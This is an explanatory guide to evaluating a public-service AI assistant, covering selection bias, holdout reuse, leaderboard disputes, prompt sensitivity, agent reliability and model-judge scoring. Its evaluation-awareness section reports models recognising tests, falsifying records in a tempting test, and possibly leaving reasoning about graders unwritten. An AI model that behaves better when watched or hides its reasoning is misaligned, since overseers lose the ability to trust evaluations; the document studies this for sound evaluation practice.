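Suppose a staff member tries 20 wordings of the assistant's instructions, all with a true pass rate of 80 percent. On 120 independent probes, each score has a standard error of 3.7 points, so some wordings will look better than others by luck. Each wording has a 0.966 probability of scoring less than 1.82 standard errors above its true rate, so the probability that all 20 do is 0.966²⁰, or about one half. The highest of the 20 scores therefore has a median 1.82 standard errors above the true rate, and a mean about 1.87 above it. On average, the highest-scoring wording would appear to pass about 87 percent of the probes, 7 points above its true rate, even though it is no better than the others.

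The calculation assumes that the 20 errors are independent. If every wording gets the same probes, an easy set raises all the scores together and doesn't affect which one wins. With a correlation of 0.5 between the scores, the expected inflation falls to 1.87 × √0.5, or about 1.3 standard errors. That is still nearly 5 points, more than many real improvements. Running only the winner on held-out probes gives an unbiased score.

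### Using a held-out set more than once

The held-out score stays unbiased only while nobody uses it to make further changes. If the staff member sees a disappointing result, edits the instructions and tries again, the new wording depends partly on the held-out probes. After enough attempts, the staff member may have fitted the instructions to the quirks of those probes without ever reading one.

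*Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) presents Thresholdout, an algorithm that lets analysts reuse a holdout set safely by limiting how much each check reveals. The analyst can examine a training set freely, but only the algorithm can read the holdout set. The analyst proposes something to measure, such as the accuracy of a new version, and the algorithm compares the results on the two sets. If they are close, it only confirms the training result. If they are far apart, it returns an estimate with calibrated random noise added, which keeps the analyst from learning much about any single item. The number of checks the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, as long as only a limited number of training results fail to hold on the holdout set.

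Dwork and colleagues give a simpler argument, based on counting. If the answers so far amount to *k* bits of information, the analyst can have followed at most 2ᵏ paths. An error bound that covers every path will also cover the one the analyst took. Suppose the city checks a new version each month for a year and learns only whether it passed the threshold. A standard worst-case bound then requires about 600 held-out probes to keep all 12 estimates within 10 points of the truth with 95 percent confidence. A single check would need about 185, and 12 checks that each revealed the exact score would need several thousand. These numbers guard against the worst possible analyst, so they are much larger than an honest team would usually need. But they are a good reason for the city to report only "passed" or "failed" from its held-out set while tuning continues.

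*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an algorithm for machine-learning competitions where teams submit many entries and see their scores on a public leaderboard. The algorithm publishes a new score, rounded to the nearest multiple of a set margin, only if it beats the team's previous best by more than that margin. Otherwise it repeats the previous best. With a margin of 2 points and a previous best of 80 percent, an entry that scores 81.5 percent would get "80" again, and one that scores 84.3 percent would get "84". This prevents competitors from exploiting small chance differences. The leaderboard's worst-case error grows with the cube root of the logarithm of the number of submissions. Under the method then used by the competition host Kaggle, it grows with the square root of the number of submissions.

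Blum and Hardt tested both methods against a deliberate attempt to inflate the score. Kaggle's method quickly became inaccurate, while the Ladder acquired only a small bias. But on entries from a real Kaggle competition, the two leaderboards did not differ significantly, because reusing the test had caused little overfitting. The Ladder would suit the city for trying out wordings but not for monitoring the live assistant, because it would still show 80 percent if a new version fell from 80 to 70.

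The International Network's method is less mathematical and easier to run. It splits items into three sets, for exploration, tuning and the final result. The guide requires these sets to be completely separate and describes mixing their uses as one of the most common and consequential mistakes in drawing out a model's capabilities. The city should therefore keep all questions from the same template in one set, because tuning on a savings question also prepares the model for a near-copy in the evaluation set.

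The split creates two problems for a small operator. With 30 held-out probes and a pass rate of 80 percent, the 95 percent interval is about 14 points either way. The held-out set also shrinks, because the analysis stage requires somebody to read the failures and fix their causes, and a probe used this way then belongs in the tuning set. The city could write perhaps ten new held-out probes each round to replace those it moves, and keep a small reserve that nobody opens until a major decision.

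Contamination does similar damage and is outside the team's control. If the city publishes its suite, or the vendor trains on customers' inputs, a later model may have been trained on the questions. NIST guards against this in an evaluation programme it announced in July 2026. According to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program*, researchers can contribute datasets, and NIST tests models on data that the developers cannot access.

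### The dispute over Chatbot Arena

On Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard, anyone can enter a prompt, read replies from two unnamed models and vote for the better one. A statistical method turns the votes into a score for each model. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) examined 2 million of these comparisons and found that some developers tested many private versions before publishing the score of one. Meta tested 27 in the run-up to its Llama 4 release.

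Singh and colleagues could not see the private versions' scores, so they tried the practice themselves. They submitted two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models in between. They also simulated the gain from choosing the best version, but their figures conflict. The main text gives about 50 points from 20 versions, and a summary box gives about 100 points from 10.

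LMArena, which runs the leaderboard, objected in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that the simulated gain depends on a spread the researchers chose arbitrarily. It estimated the real effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, shrinking as new votes arrive. It also pointed out that the confidence intervals of the identical copies overlap, that its testing policy had been public since March 2024, and that any developer may test several versions if capacity allows. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the resulting score as provisional until it had 2,000 fresh votes.

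Both sides had an interest in the outcome, since several of the researchers work for Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and LMArena runs it. LMArena's criticism of the simulation seems fair about the size of the effect. The difference between the identical copies is only about 1.1 times its standard error, so it is ordinary noise. But the complaint about selection still stands even though the intervals overlap, because a developer who publishes the best of many scores benefits from this kind of noise. Fresh votes are the right remedy, and they work best when counted separately. Pooling 2,000 votes that guided the choice with 2,000 fresh ones, for example, would leave half of the inflation in place.

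The two sides also disagree about training on the leaderboard's data. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of leaderboard data in a model's training from zero to 70 percent, its win rate on ArenaHard, a related benchmark, rose from 23.5 to 49.9 percent, with limited benefits on other tasks. LMArena replied that ArenaHard is a fixed set of 500 prompts scored by a language model, so the result does not measure a gain on Chatbot Arena. That is correct, but the experiment is still good evidence that training on test-like material can raise a test score without much general improvement.

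### Linking an old suite to its replacement

Rules change and questions leak, so the city eventually has to replace its suite. Anchor probes, which appear unchanged in both the old and new suites, let the city distinguish a change in the assistant from a change in the test. In this invented example, each suite has 120 probes, 40 of which are anchors.

| Version of the assistant | Anchor probes passed | Other probes passed | Total |
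|---|---|---|---|
| March, old suite | 34 of 40 | 74 of 80 | 108 of 120 (90%) |
| June, new suite | 35 of 40 | 59 of 80 | 94 of 120 (78%) |

Most of the roughly 12-point fall in the assistant's total score probably comes from harder new questions, because its score on the anchors rose from 85 to 87.5 percent. If the rest of the old suite had improved by the same 2.5 points, the June version would have scored about 92.5 percent on it.

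With only 40 anchors, the estimate of the change between versions is imprecise. Suppose three anchors went from fail to pass and two went from pass to fail. The 95 percent interval for the change runs from a fall of about 8 points to a rise of about 13, so a real decline remains possible. If the vendor still offers the March model, the city should also run that model on the new suite to compare the versions on all 120 probes.

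Adding 2.5 points also assumes that a point represents the same amount of improvement everywhere on the scale. On the log-odds scale from the mixed model, going from 90 to 95 percent is about three times as large a step as going from 70 to 75. The anchors also have to keep measuring the same thing. If the council changes the savings limit, a probe about the limit has a new correct answer and is no longer an anchor. And if the team has spent a year fixing failures on the anchors, the anchor scores will overstate the improvement residents experience.

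METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, went through such a replacement. It measures a model's time horizon, which is how long humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50 percent success rate. In January 2026 it expanded its suite from 170 to 228 tasks. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) lists 73 additions, 15 removals and 53 revisions, which leaves 102 tasks unchanged. METR ran 14 of its 33 earlier models on the new suite. Most of the new estimates fell within the old confidence intervals, but the estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 percent and the estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 percent. The estimated doubling time of the horizon since 2023 shortened from 165 to 131 days. METR attributes this mainly to a slightly different mix of tasks, which would have been hard to identify as the cause without rerunning old models.

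METR changed its testing software at the same time, and checked the effect of that change separately by running five models on the old tasks with both the old and new software. Two of the models scored significantly higher with the old software. A city that replaces its test suite and scoring script in the same round needs a similar check to know which one changed the score.

Even on a well-linked scale, equal steps can differ in difficulty. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's 228 tasks and found that tasks that take people 30 minutes are hardly more difficult for AI models than tasks that take 2 minutes. A model can therefore go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

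### Suites that become too easy

A saturated suite fails to separate good models and also gives imprecise estimates of how good they are. On METR's original suite, the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 was 4.4 times its estimated horizon, because few tasks were long enough to show where the model would start to fail. Raising the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31 reduced this to 2.3 times, but METR acknowledged that even the expanded suite had relatively few tasks that the latest models could not complete. METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) explains that most of the tasks behind the original estimates took people eight hours or less, so METR has to build more tasks as capabilities advance.

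Opus 4.5 had the longest horizon in the January table, at a little over five hours, and fewer than one in seven tasks in the January suite had an estimated length of eight hours or more. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities relevant to AI research and development were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. METR's update added tasks that were more open-ended and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). METR had expanded its suite by a third only ten months earlier.

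Harder tasks cost more to build. *Time Horizon 1.1* gives measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks and estimates for the rest. The LessWrong essay *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* calculates that two human attempts at each of 50 new 32-hour tasks would take more than 3,200 hours of specialists' time and could easily cost over a million dollars. Some tasks that models still fail are also hard to score automatically. For the November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff judged none of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. This task is demanding, but an expert has to mark each answer.

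Saturation is a smaller problem for the city than for METR, which wants to find the limit of what models can do. If the assistant passes all 40 anchors in every round, the city can't use them to choose between two good models. It can still run them after each edit to detect regressions, because any repeated failure suggests that something has changed. When it next has to choose between models, it will need harder probes, and it could reasonably start with recent questions that caseworkers themselves had to look up.

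## Experiments on probes, prompts and test conditions

A pass rate can change even when the model and the meaning of the probes stay the same. For example, some probes that used to pass may fail after a caseworker rewords a question or a developer changes the layout of a prompt. Researchers have measured such effects in controlled experiments.

### Wording, layout and answer matching

In *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design*, Sclar, Choi and colleagues (2023) changed only the layout of prompts: capital letters, spacing, the punctuation after a label, or the numbering of answer options. They tried ten random layouts for each of 53 classification and multiple-choice tasks, on models such as Meta's LLaMA-2. The median gap in accuracy between the best and worst layouts was 7.5 percentage points. The largest gap was 76 points, for LLaMA-2-13B.

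Layout could also change which model scored higher. In comparisons of the 13-billion-parameter and 70-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, when one model led by at least 2 points under one layout, the other led by at least 2 points under a different layout about 14 percent of the time. In roughly three-quarters of these reversals, both leads were statistically significant, so testing more questions in a single layout would not have revealed the problem.

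Much of this instability probably came from the scoring. Sclar and colleagues mostly checked whether the model gave the correct option the highest probability, without reading a written reply. In *Flaw or Artifact?*, Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) compared such rigid methods with a model judge that checks whether a reply means the same as the correct answer, using seven models, six benchmarks and 12 versions of the instructions. On a science benchmark, Gemma-2's accuracy had a standard deviation of 28 points across the 12 versions under probability scoring, and half a point under the judge. The average correlation between rankings of four open models rose from 0.30 to 0.92, where 1 means the same order every time.

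On a mathematics benchmark, a script that recognised equivalent expressions gave rankings about as stable as the judge's, so automatic scoring was not itself the problem. If the city's script passed only replies containing "£8,000" (an invented limit), it would wrongly fail an assistant that wrote "8,000 pounds".

Average scores can stay stable while individual answers vary, because gains on some questions offset losses on others. When people marked a sample of the replies, only 73 percent of questions got the same verdict under all 12 versions, and on a graduate-level science test only 52 percent did. A stable average may be acceptable for ranking models, but it doesn't help a resident whose phrasing produces the wrong answer.

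Prompt wording has small average effects on more recent models when the questions are self-contained. In *AI Achieves a Perfect LSAT Score*, Ku (2026) gave 1,037 questions from the American law school admission test to eight reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. One prompt contained only the question, another added an expert persona and a detailed method, and a third required a single-letter answer. GPT-5 scored between 98.6 and 98.8 percent under all three, and Claude Opus 4 between 97.8 and 98.0 percent. Scores this close to 100 leave little room for wording to make a difference. Two small models scored between 57 and 63 percent, and Ku could not establish that their results under different prompts were equivalent to within 2 points. On a separate test of 77 questions, one of them scored between 53 and 70 percent depending on the prompt, but the difference disappeared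 on the larger set.

*When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) tests whether rewording a prompt changes a model's choices, such as whether to shelter a dog or a watercolour from the rain first. Each rewording had to pass checks that it kept the meaning and constraints, read naturally and really differed from the original. Across 262 matched prompts and four models, the researchers detected no statistically reliable shift. Answers to survey questions may be less stable. *Prompt Robustness Is Task-Dependent* (2026) cites several studies in which paraphrasing the questions or reordering the answer options strongly affected models' answers about politics and values.

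*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (October 2026) still treats sensitivity to prompts as well documented. But one of its starkest examples, a 45-point gap between the best and worst prompts, comes from Llama-2-70B-chat, a 2023 model. An operator using a current model should expect much smaller swings on simple questions, if the scoring accepts any correct wording. The city's assistant has an additional weakness, because its search may return different passages when a question is reworded.

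### The Princeton reliability study

Agents, which take a series of actions using tools, have more opportunities to go wrong than a model answering one question. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested agents under several kinds of changed conditions. Princeton University's comment to NIST drew on an earlier version of this study, which covered 14 models. The conference version covers 15 models, released between March 2024 and May 2026.

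The study divides reliability into four dimensions and uses two benchmarks. GAIA contains questions that require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. In τ-bench, simulated airline customers ask an agent to change bookings or issue refunds, and the agent succeeds if the database ends up in the correct state.

| Dimension | Test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Run every task five times | Similarity of the outcomes, the actions taken and the resources used |
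| Robustness | Reword each task five ways; inject faults such as time-outs; change data formats and field names | Accuracy under the changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, up to a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | After each task, ask the agent for its confidence from 0 to 100 | One minus the average squared gap between confidence and outcome |
| Safety | Have a model judge look for broken rules, such as a refund of the wrong amount | One minus the share of tasks with a violation multiplied by the average severity |

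The consistency score for outcomes is (2*p* − 1)², where *p* is the share of successful runs on a task. Five successes in five runs score 1, four score 0.36 and three score 0.04. The overall reliability score averages consistency, robustness and predictability. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide a rare but catastrophic failure.

Over the period, accuracy rose steadily while overall reliability improved only slightly, with moderate gains on τ-bench and hardly any on GAIA. Outcomes still varied from run to run, even at a temperature of zero, because differences in server load and numerical rounding can change an answer. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones.

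Rewording caused little loss for most leading models on τ-bench but pronounced drops for several on GAIA. According to the researchers, this is because an airline request leads to a narrow set of valid actions, whereas a slightly different reading of an open question can start a different web search. This fits the small effects that Ku found on single questions.

Newer models were more predictable in one respect. They were better calibrated, so their stated confidence was closer to their actual success rate. But on GAIA they did not get better at discrimination, which means giving higher confidence to tasks they would complete than to those they would fail. An assistant that reports 70 percent confidence on every question and is right 70 percent of the time is perfectly calibrated, but the city could not use its confidence to decide which residents to refer to a caseworker.

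The consistency score can fall when an agent improves. An agent that fails a task in all five runs gets a perfect score, but if a better version succeeds in four of the five, the score drops to 0.36. Part of the gap between accuracy and reliability may therefore come from the formula. The rewordings can also make a question easier. One original question asks for the population of the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, and a reworded version names both France and Paris, which removes two of the steps. The clean-up that the researchers describe removes formatting remnants and very short texts but doesn't check the meaning.

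The fault test exposes agents to few errors. The software triggers a fault on 20 percent of calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retries up to three times, with successive recovery chances of 30, 50 and 70 percent. All three retries fail with a probability of 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 10 percent, so only about 2 percent of calls return an error to the agent. The high scores on this test are therefore weak evidence that agents cope well with broken tools. The researchers also note that they used only two benchmarks and one agent design for each.

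Grading errors in τ-bench made agents look overconfident, which distorted their calibration scores. An earlier audit had found errors in 24 of the benchmark's 50 airline tasks, such as wrong answers and ambiguous instructions, so Rabanser and colleagues based their results on the other 26. Accuracy was also higher on those 26 tasks.

Suppose an agent reports 90 percent confidence on each of 50 tasks and solves 45. If the answer key wrongly fails ten of those 45, the measured success rate is 70 percent, and a well-calibrated agent looks overconfident by 20 points. Consistency did not reliably improve on the corrected set, perhaps because a wrong key can fail the same answer in every run. If the city's assistant seems confident and wrong, a caseworker should check the key against the current rules before anyone edits the prompt.

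### Adding rules to a prompt

An operator also changes the test conditions whenever it edits its own instructions. Commey studied this with an ablation, which adds or removes parts of a system to see what each one does. He tested two small open models with five versions of a prompt on three tasks, with 30 cases per task. This table shows how many cases passed on two of the tasks under four of the prompts.

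| Task and model | Baseline | Generic rules added to the user's prompt | Full "improved" system prompt | General guidance that preserves the task's own rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraction, Llama 3 8B | 0 | 2 | 28 | 29 |
| Extraction, Qwen 2.5 7B | 4 | 22 | 30 | 25 |
| Citation, Llama 3 8B | 19 | 22 | 16 | 16 |
| Citation, Qwen 2.5 7B | 26 | 9 | 16 | 21 |

The extraction task required a reply in pure JSON, a structured data format. Under the baseline prompt, the models often wrapped the JSON in formatting marks or explanations, which the script counted as a failure. Stronger output instructions mostly fixed this problem, so the jump from 0 to 28 is weak evidence that Llama 3 understood the documents any better.

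On the citation task, generic rules cut Qwen's passes from 26 to 9. The 95 percent intervals for the pass rates (70 to 95 percent and 17 to 48 percent) do not overlap, so the fall is unlikely to be due to chance. With the same rules, Llama 3's passes rose from 19 to 22. Even guidance written to avoid any conflict with the task reduced both models' citation passes, although Llama 3's loss of three cases could easily be due to chance.

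The experiment used only two small models and 30 cases per task, so it can't show how often a sensible-looking edit does this much harm, or whether a much larger model would be affected the same way. The 30 citation cases were expanded from 15 handwritten ones using templates, so they provide less independent evidence than 30 separately written cases would. Commey ran each case once and wrote the prompts, tasks and checks himself. The citation check looks only for a citation marker and expected terms, so a reply can pass even if the passage it cites doesn't support it.

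### Evaluation awareness

Evaluation awareness is a model's detection that it is being tested. A model that detects a test may behave better than it would with real users, or worse if it treats the simulation as having no consequences. For example, the city's assistant might decline to rule on a houseboat question in a neatly written probe but guess when a resident asks a similar one.

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) measures whether a model can tell evaluations from real use when asked. The researchers collected 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. A model reads a transcript and answers closed questions about it, such as whether the output will serve a user or be scored. The transcript's score is the share of answers that label it an evaluation. The researchers use a fifth of the transcripts to choose up to five questions that work best for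 each model from a pool of 20.

The main measure, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen one from real use, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. The 12 models tested scored between 0.76 and 0.89, with Claude Opus 4.6 the highest. Within each family of closed models, the newest scored highest.

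The researchers also found two ways to get this measurement wrong. First, using a fixed set of questions for every model lowered the measured ability of some models by up to 0.08. Second, the choice of transcripts can skew the results. When six models each judged real-use transcripts from all six, every judge rated Claude's as more like real use than those from GPT or Gemini models. Which model produced a transcript explained 11.25 percent of the variation in scores. A test that mixes transcripts carelessly would therefore partly measure whether a model responds to Claude's style. Li and colleagues recommend using real conversations from the same model family as the model under test.

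AUROC reduces the effect of asking a leading question, because a hint that raises all the scores equally leaves their order unchanged. It doesn't help if the hint affects some kinds of transcript more than others, or if a model answers dishonestly. The public conversations may also differ from a provider's real traffic. Most importantly for the city, a high AUROC shows only that a model can recognise tests when prompted to look for them, not that it does so unprompted or changes its behaviour as a result.

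Searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about tests has the opposite limitation, because it finds only awareness that the model states. Li and colleagues cite earlier research in which models without a visible reasoning stage mentioned tests less than 1 percent of the time, but did not obviously behave as though they were unaware of being tested.

OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (2026) shows how hard it is to tell why a model does not mention testing or oversight in its written reasoning. During one stage of training for the company's o3 model, which included no alignment training, the rate at which the model explicitly recognised alignment tests, which check for unwanted behaviour such as deception, rose from 2 to 20.6 percent. Later, in a test that tempts the model to falsify records, reasoning about graders or oversight fell from 54.9 to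 2.7 percent by the time of release, and misaligned actions fell from 95.2 to 0.7 percent. OpenAI could not yet tell whether the model had learned to behave well for good reasons or had learned to leave this reasoning unwritten.

*A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) describes a model designed to add an arbitrary marker to its reply whenever it recognises a test, while never mentioning the test in words. Researchers can use the marker as a label to check other methods of detecting this hidden awareness.

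The city can't inspect its vendor's model in this way, but it can write each uncovered question in two versions, one in a caseworker's tidy prose and one in the style of a resident's message, and compare the results. A difference would not prove evaluation awareness, since the change in wording could also explain it. But if the assistant correctly declines only the tidy version, the city should base its decision on the results from the resident-style version.

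### Settings to fix and record

The text around a probe can determine the whole result. *Augur* (2026) reports on models that give a verdict on proposed product and policy changes. With a generic prompt, one fine-tuned model got none of 11 cases right, because it gave verdicts outside the five that the scoring allowed. With the live application's prompt, the same model got 73 percent right. Eleven cases are too few to estimate its accuracy, but a difference this large is a good reason to test with the exact live prompt.

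An agent's scaffold, the software that organises its steps and gives it tools, also affects its scores. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models with three scaffolds, making three attempts at each question. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed by 28 points between scaffolds when runs affected by a software defect were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. The simplest scaffold also had a different web tool, so its structure can't explain the whole gap. The size of the effect depends on the task. Starace cites a much larger study of safety benchmarks that found only small scaffold effects once the question format stayed the same.

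The amount of reasoning is another easily overlooked setting. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that accuracy on a hard mathematics benchmark rose from 25.3 to 65.6 percent as the model's reasoning effort increased, while scores on saturated benchmarks stayed about the same. In Ku's study, turning reasoning off lowered leading models' scores by up to 8 points. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds three related choices: the token budget (how much text a model can process and write), whether the software condenses earlier text to save space, and whether the model may resubmit an answer.

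For a regular round, the city should copy the live assistant's settings and record them with the results.

| Setting | What to record |
|---|---|
| Model | Exact version, provider, and start and end times of the run |
| Prompt | Full system prompt and template, including the layout |
| Probes | Exact wording of each version, and who checked that rewordings keep the meaning |
| Search and tools | Version of the rules searched, passages returned, tool descriptions and any faults |
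| Scaffold | Code version, order of steps, and limits on retries and resubmissions |
| Reasoning and sampling | Effort level, temperature, token budget and any condensing of earlier text |
| Repetition | Runs per probe, and how the score treats time-outs and errors |
| Scoring | Date of the answer key, matching rules or judge prompt, and number of unscorable replies |
| Signs of a test | Artificial names, placeholder data or instructions that real conversations lack |

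The operator can't always choose these values. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) notes that several reasoning models, including GPT-5, accept only a temperature of 1. Starace used dated model versions where possible, but could not for a preview version of Gemini. If the city's vendor offers no fixed version, the city can run its anchor probes at the start and end of the round. If the results differ by more than repeated runs normally do, the model may have changed during the round.

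## Experiments on scoring by people and by models

After the run, the city has to score 120 replies. A scorer that keeps making the same kind of mistake can shift the pass rate just as a change in the assistant would, so the city also has to measure its scorers' errors.

### Four ways to score a reply

| Method | Sound when | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | Only one string is correct, such as the letter of a multiple-choice option | Fails correct answers in other words or formats |
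| Programmatic check | Code can test the property, such as whether the reply gives the right date in any usual format | Ignores the rest of the reply, even if it contradicts the date |
| Human rating | The score depends on meaning, and the raters know the subject | Slow and costly, and raters disagree |
| Model judge | The score depends on meaning, there are many replies, and the judge's verdicts match human labels on a sample | Can repeat one mistake across every reply |

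The city can use several scoring methods in one round, such as a script to check the savings limit and a caseworker to judge the houseboat reply. The International Network asks evaluators to decide explicitly whether and how to automate scoring as part of the test design. It also asks them to weigh model judges, whose verdicts can vary from run to run, against rule-based checks.

### Writing and testing a rubric

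This invented example shows one item from the city's rubric, its written scoring criteria, before and after revision.

| | Rubric item |
|---|---|
| Before | The reply does not go beyond the published rules. Score from 1 to 5. |
| After | Does the reply give a ruling on a matter that the rules do not cover? Answer yes if any sentence states or implies what the council would decide, even with a word like "probably". Answer no if the reply only quotes a related rule and says that it may not apply. *Yes:* "Mooring fees normally count as rent, but check with a caseworker." *No:* "The rules cover rent for houses and flats. They do not mention moorings." |

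To test the first version, two caseworkers separately score the same 40 replies, including plenty of borderline ones. One gives the "normally count as rent" reply a 4 because it mentions a caseworker, and the other gives it a 2 because it guesses. The revised item settles this case and leaves the referral to a separate item. The caseworkers then need fresh replies for the next test, because the new wording already answers the old disagreements. (They will probably revise it again as they read more outputs.)

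*ResearchRubrics* (2025) compared human and model scores on a benchmark with 2,593 criteria and found that replacing a three-level scale with yes or no raised agreement by about 20 percentage points. Some of that gain is automatic, because two options leave less room for disagreement. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025), judges and experts agreed in 78 to 84 percent of cases on whether a research plan addressed its requirements, but in only 50 to 66 percent on whether its execution was clear. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) cites research in which examples, added context and a separate judge call for each criterion tended to help, while more complex rubrics hurt.

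*Agreement Without Alignment* also tested a way of clarifying rubrics without human labels. The judges then agreed more with one another but no more with people. If the city let a model rewrite the item until three judges gave the same verdicts, all three might accept "normally count as rent".

### Kappa and rare failures

Raw agreement is the share of replies on which two scorers give the same verdict. It can look high when failures are rare, because two scorers who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

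κ = ( *p*ₒ − *p*ₑ ) / ( 1 − *p*ₑ )

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each scorer uses each verdict. Perfect agreement gives 1 and chance agreement gives 0.

Suppose a caseworker fails 6 of 100 replies and a model judge also fails 6, but only one reply is on both lists. They agree on that failure and on 89 passes, or 90 percent of replies. They would agree on 88.7 percent by chance (0.06 × 0.06 + 0.94 × 0.94), so kappa is only about 0.11. A judge that passed every reply would be useless because it would miss all 6 failures, but it would still have 94 percent raw agreement, with a kappa of 0.

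In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges in about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, where experts had compared pairs of chatbot answers, the highest kappa was 0.51, for a judge with 85 percent raw agreement. The researchers attribute the gap between these two figures to chance, but their raw figure leaves out pairs that the experts called a tie. At their assumed chance level of one third, 85 percent agreement would give a kappa of about 0.77, so most of the gap seems to come from the ties.

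Kappa also depends on how common failures are. A judge that catches 80 percent of bad replies and clears 95 percent of good ones has a kappa of 0.75 if half the replies are bad, but 0.55 if only 5 percent are. The city should therefore report the percentage of bad replies caught and the percentage of good replies cleared alongside kappa.

### How closely judges match experts

A judge can't be expected to agree with experts much more than the experts agree with one another. Three studies measured both kinds of agreement. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) compared judges with five experts on 135 examples. *What Users Cannot See* (2026) compared judges with two clinically trained raters of emotional support. *The Alien Space of Science* (2026) collected 50 expert judgments on ten pairs of research reports.

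| Task | Judge with experts | Experts with one another |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific laws, validity | κ = 0.82 | κ = 0.82 to 0.91 |
| Scientific laws, memorisation | κ = 0.77 | κ = 0.62 to 0.88 |
| Emotional support, three criteria | κ = 0.63 to 0.72 | κ = 0.80, 0.69 and 0.40 |
| Research reports | 68% | 58% |

These results are encouraging, but they don't show that judges outperform experts. The emotional support study compared the judges with the average of two experts, which is steadier than either expert alone. The reports study has only ten pairs, and the 95 percent interval for the judge runs from 54 to 80 percent.

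A model judge's measured agreement with people can change considerably with the choice of reference. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) reviewed 13 studies in which raw agreement with experts ranged from 66 to 96 percent, with a median of 83. In one study, a judge matched at least one expert on 83 percent of cases but matched the majority on only 51 percent. Agreement can also be low when people vote for the answer they like. GPT-5.2 matched 68 percent of about 55,000 such votes in *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026).

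Cheaper human raters are not necessarily better than a model judge. *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026) found that two model judges agreed with experts much more than crowdworkers did on three of four criteria for summaries. The city's reference labels should come from caseworkers.

### Order, length, authorship and language

When a judge compares two replies, their order can affect its choice. Norman and colleagues presented each pair in both orders, so an unbiased judge would choose the first reply half the time. The deviation from half ranged from 0.2 percentage points for Gemini 2.5 Pro to 19 points for Qwen 3 8B. Repeating the test would not have exposed Qwen's bias, because its test–retest reliability was 0.992. Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found in *Who Judges Matters* that swapping the order changed the winner in 55.4 percent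 of pairs judged by older open models.

The usual remedy for order effects is to have the judge compare the two replies in both orders and count a tie if its preference reverses, but this discards information. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), this remedy reduced three judges' accuracy by 6.5 to 11.1 points on a deliberately tricky test. The city can avoid the problem by scoring each reply separately against the rubric.

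The evidence on whether judges favor longer answers is mixed. Norman and colleagues found almost no correlation between length and verdict for any of their 21 judges, but they used only one rubric. *Judging the Judges* padded answers with filler and found that some judges preferred the longer version, while Claude slightly preferred the shorter one. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, when people called a pair a tie but the judge picked a winner, it picked the longer answer 68.7 percent of the time. The city can check its own judge by adding a harmless paragraph to some replies and rescoring them.

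A judge may also favour its own outputs, but a high score for them could mean that they are good. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) separates bias from quality by comparing the judge's scores with reference judgments of quality. Awuni and colleagues instead held the answers fixed and changed the judge. The Qwen judge gave answers from Qwen models 62 percent support, while the other three judges gave them about 54 percent. All four model families showed this effect, which ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points. It shrank by 61 percent when the researchers accounted for how predictable the text was to each judge, so familiarity may explain much of it.

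The effect varies with the task. On medical conversations, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that one Gemma model overrated itself by nearly 11 points, while Llama models showed no strong preference. The bias was comparatively low on criteria that are easier to verify. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found no self-preference in blind scoring of a task without a right answer, but labelling a selection as the judge's own raised its score regardless of who had made it. The city should hide authorship from the judge and use a judge from a different model family than the assistant's.

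Language can also change verdicts. Yin (2026), in *Does the Judge Prefer English?*, took 419 pairs of answers in which the better answer was known and instructed a model to produce a Chinese version and a mixed Chinese-English version of each pair, preserving every error. Four judges then compared the answers in all three versions and in both orders. These comparisons and a separate test of translated answers produced 13,408 judgments in total.

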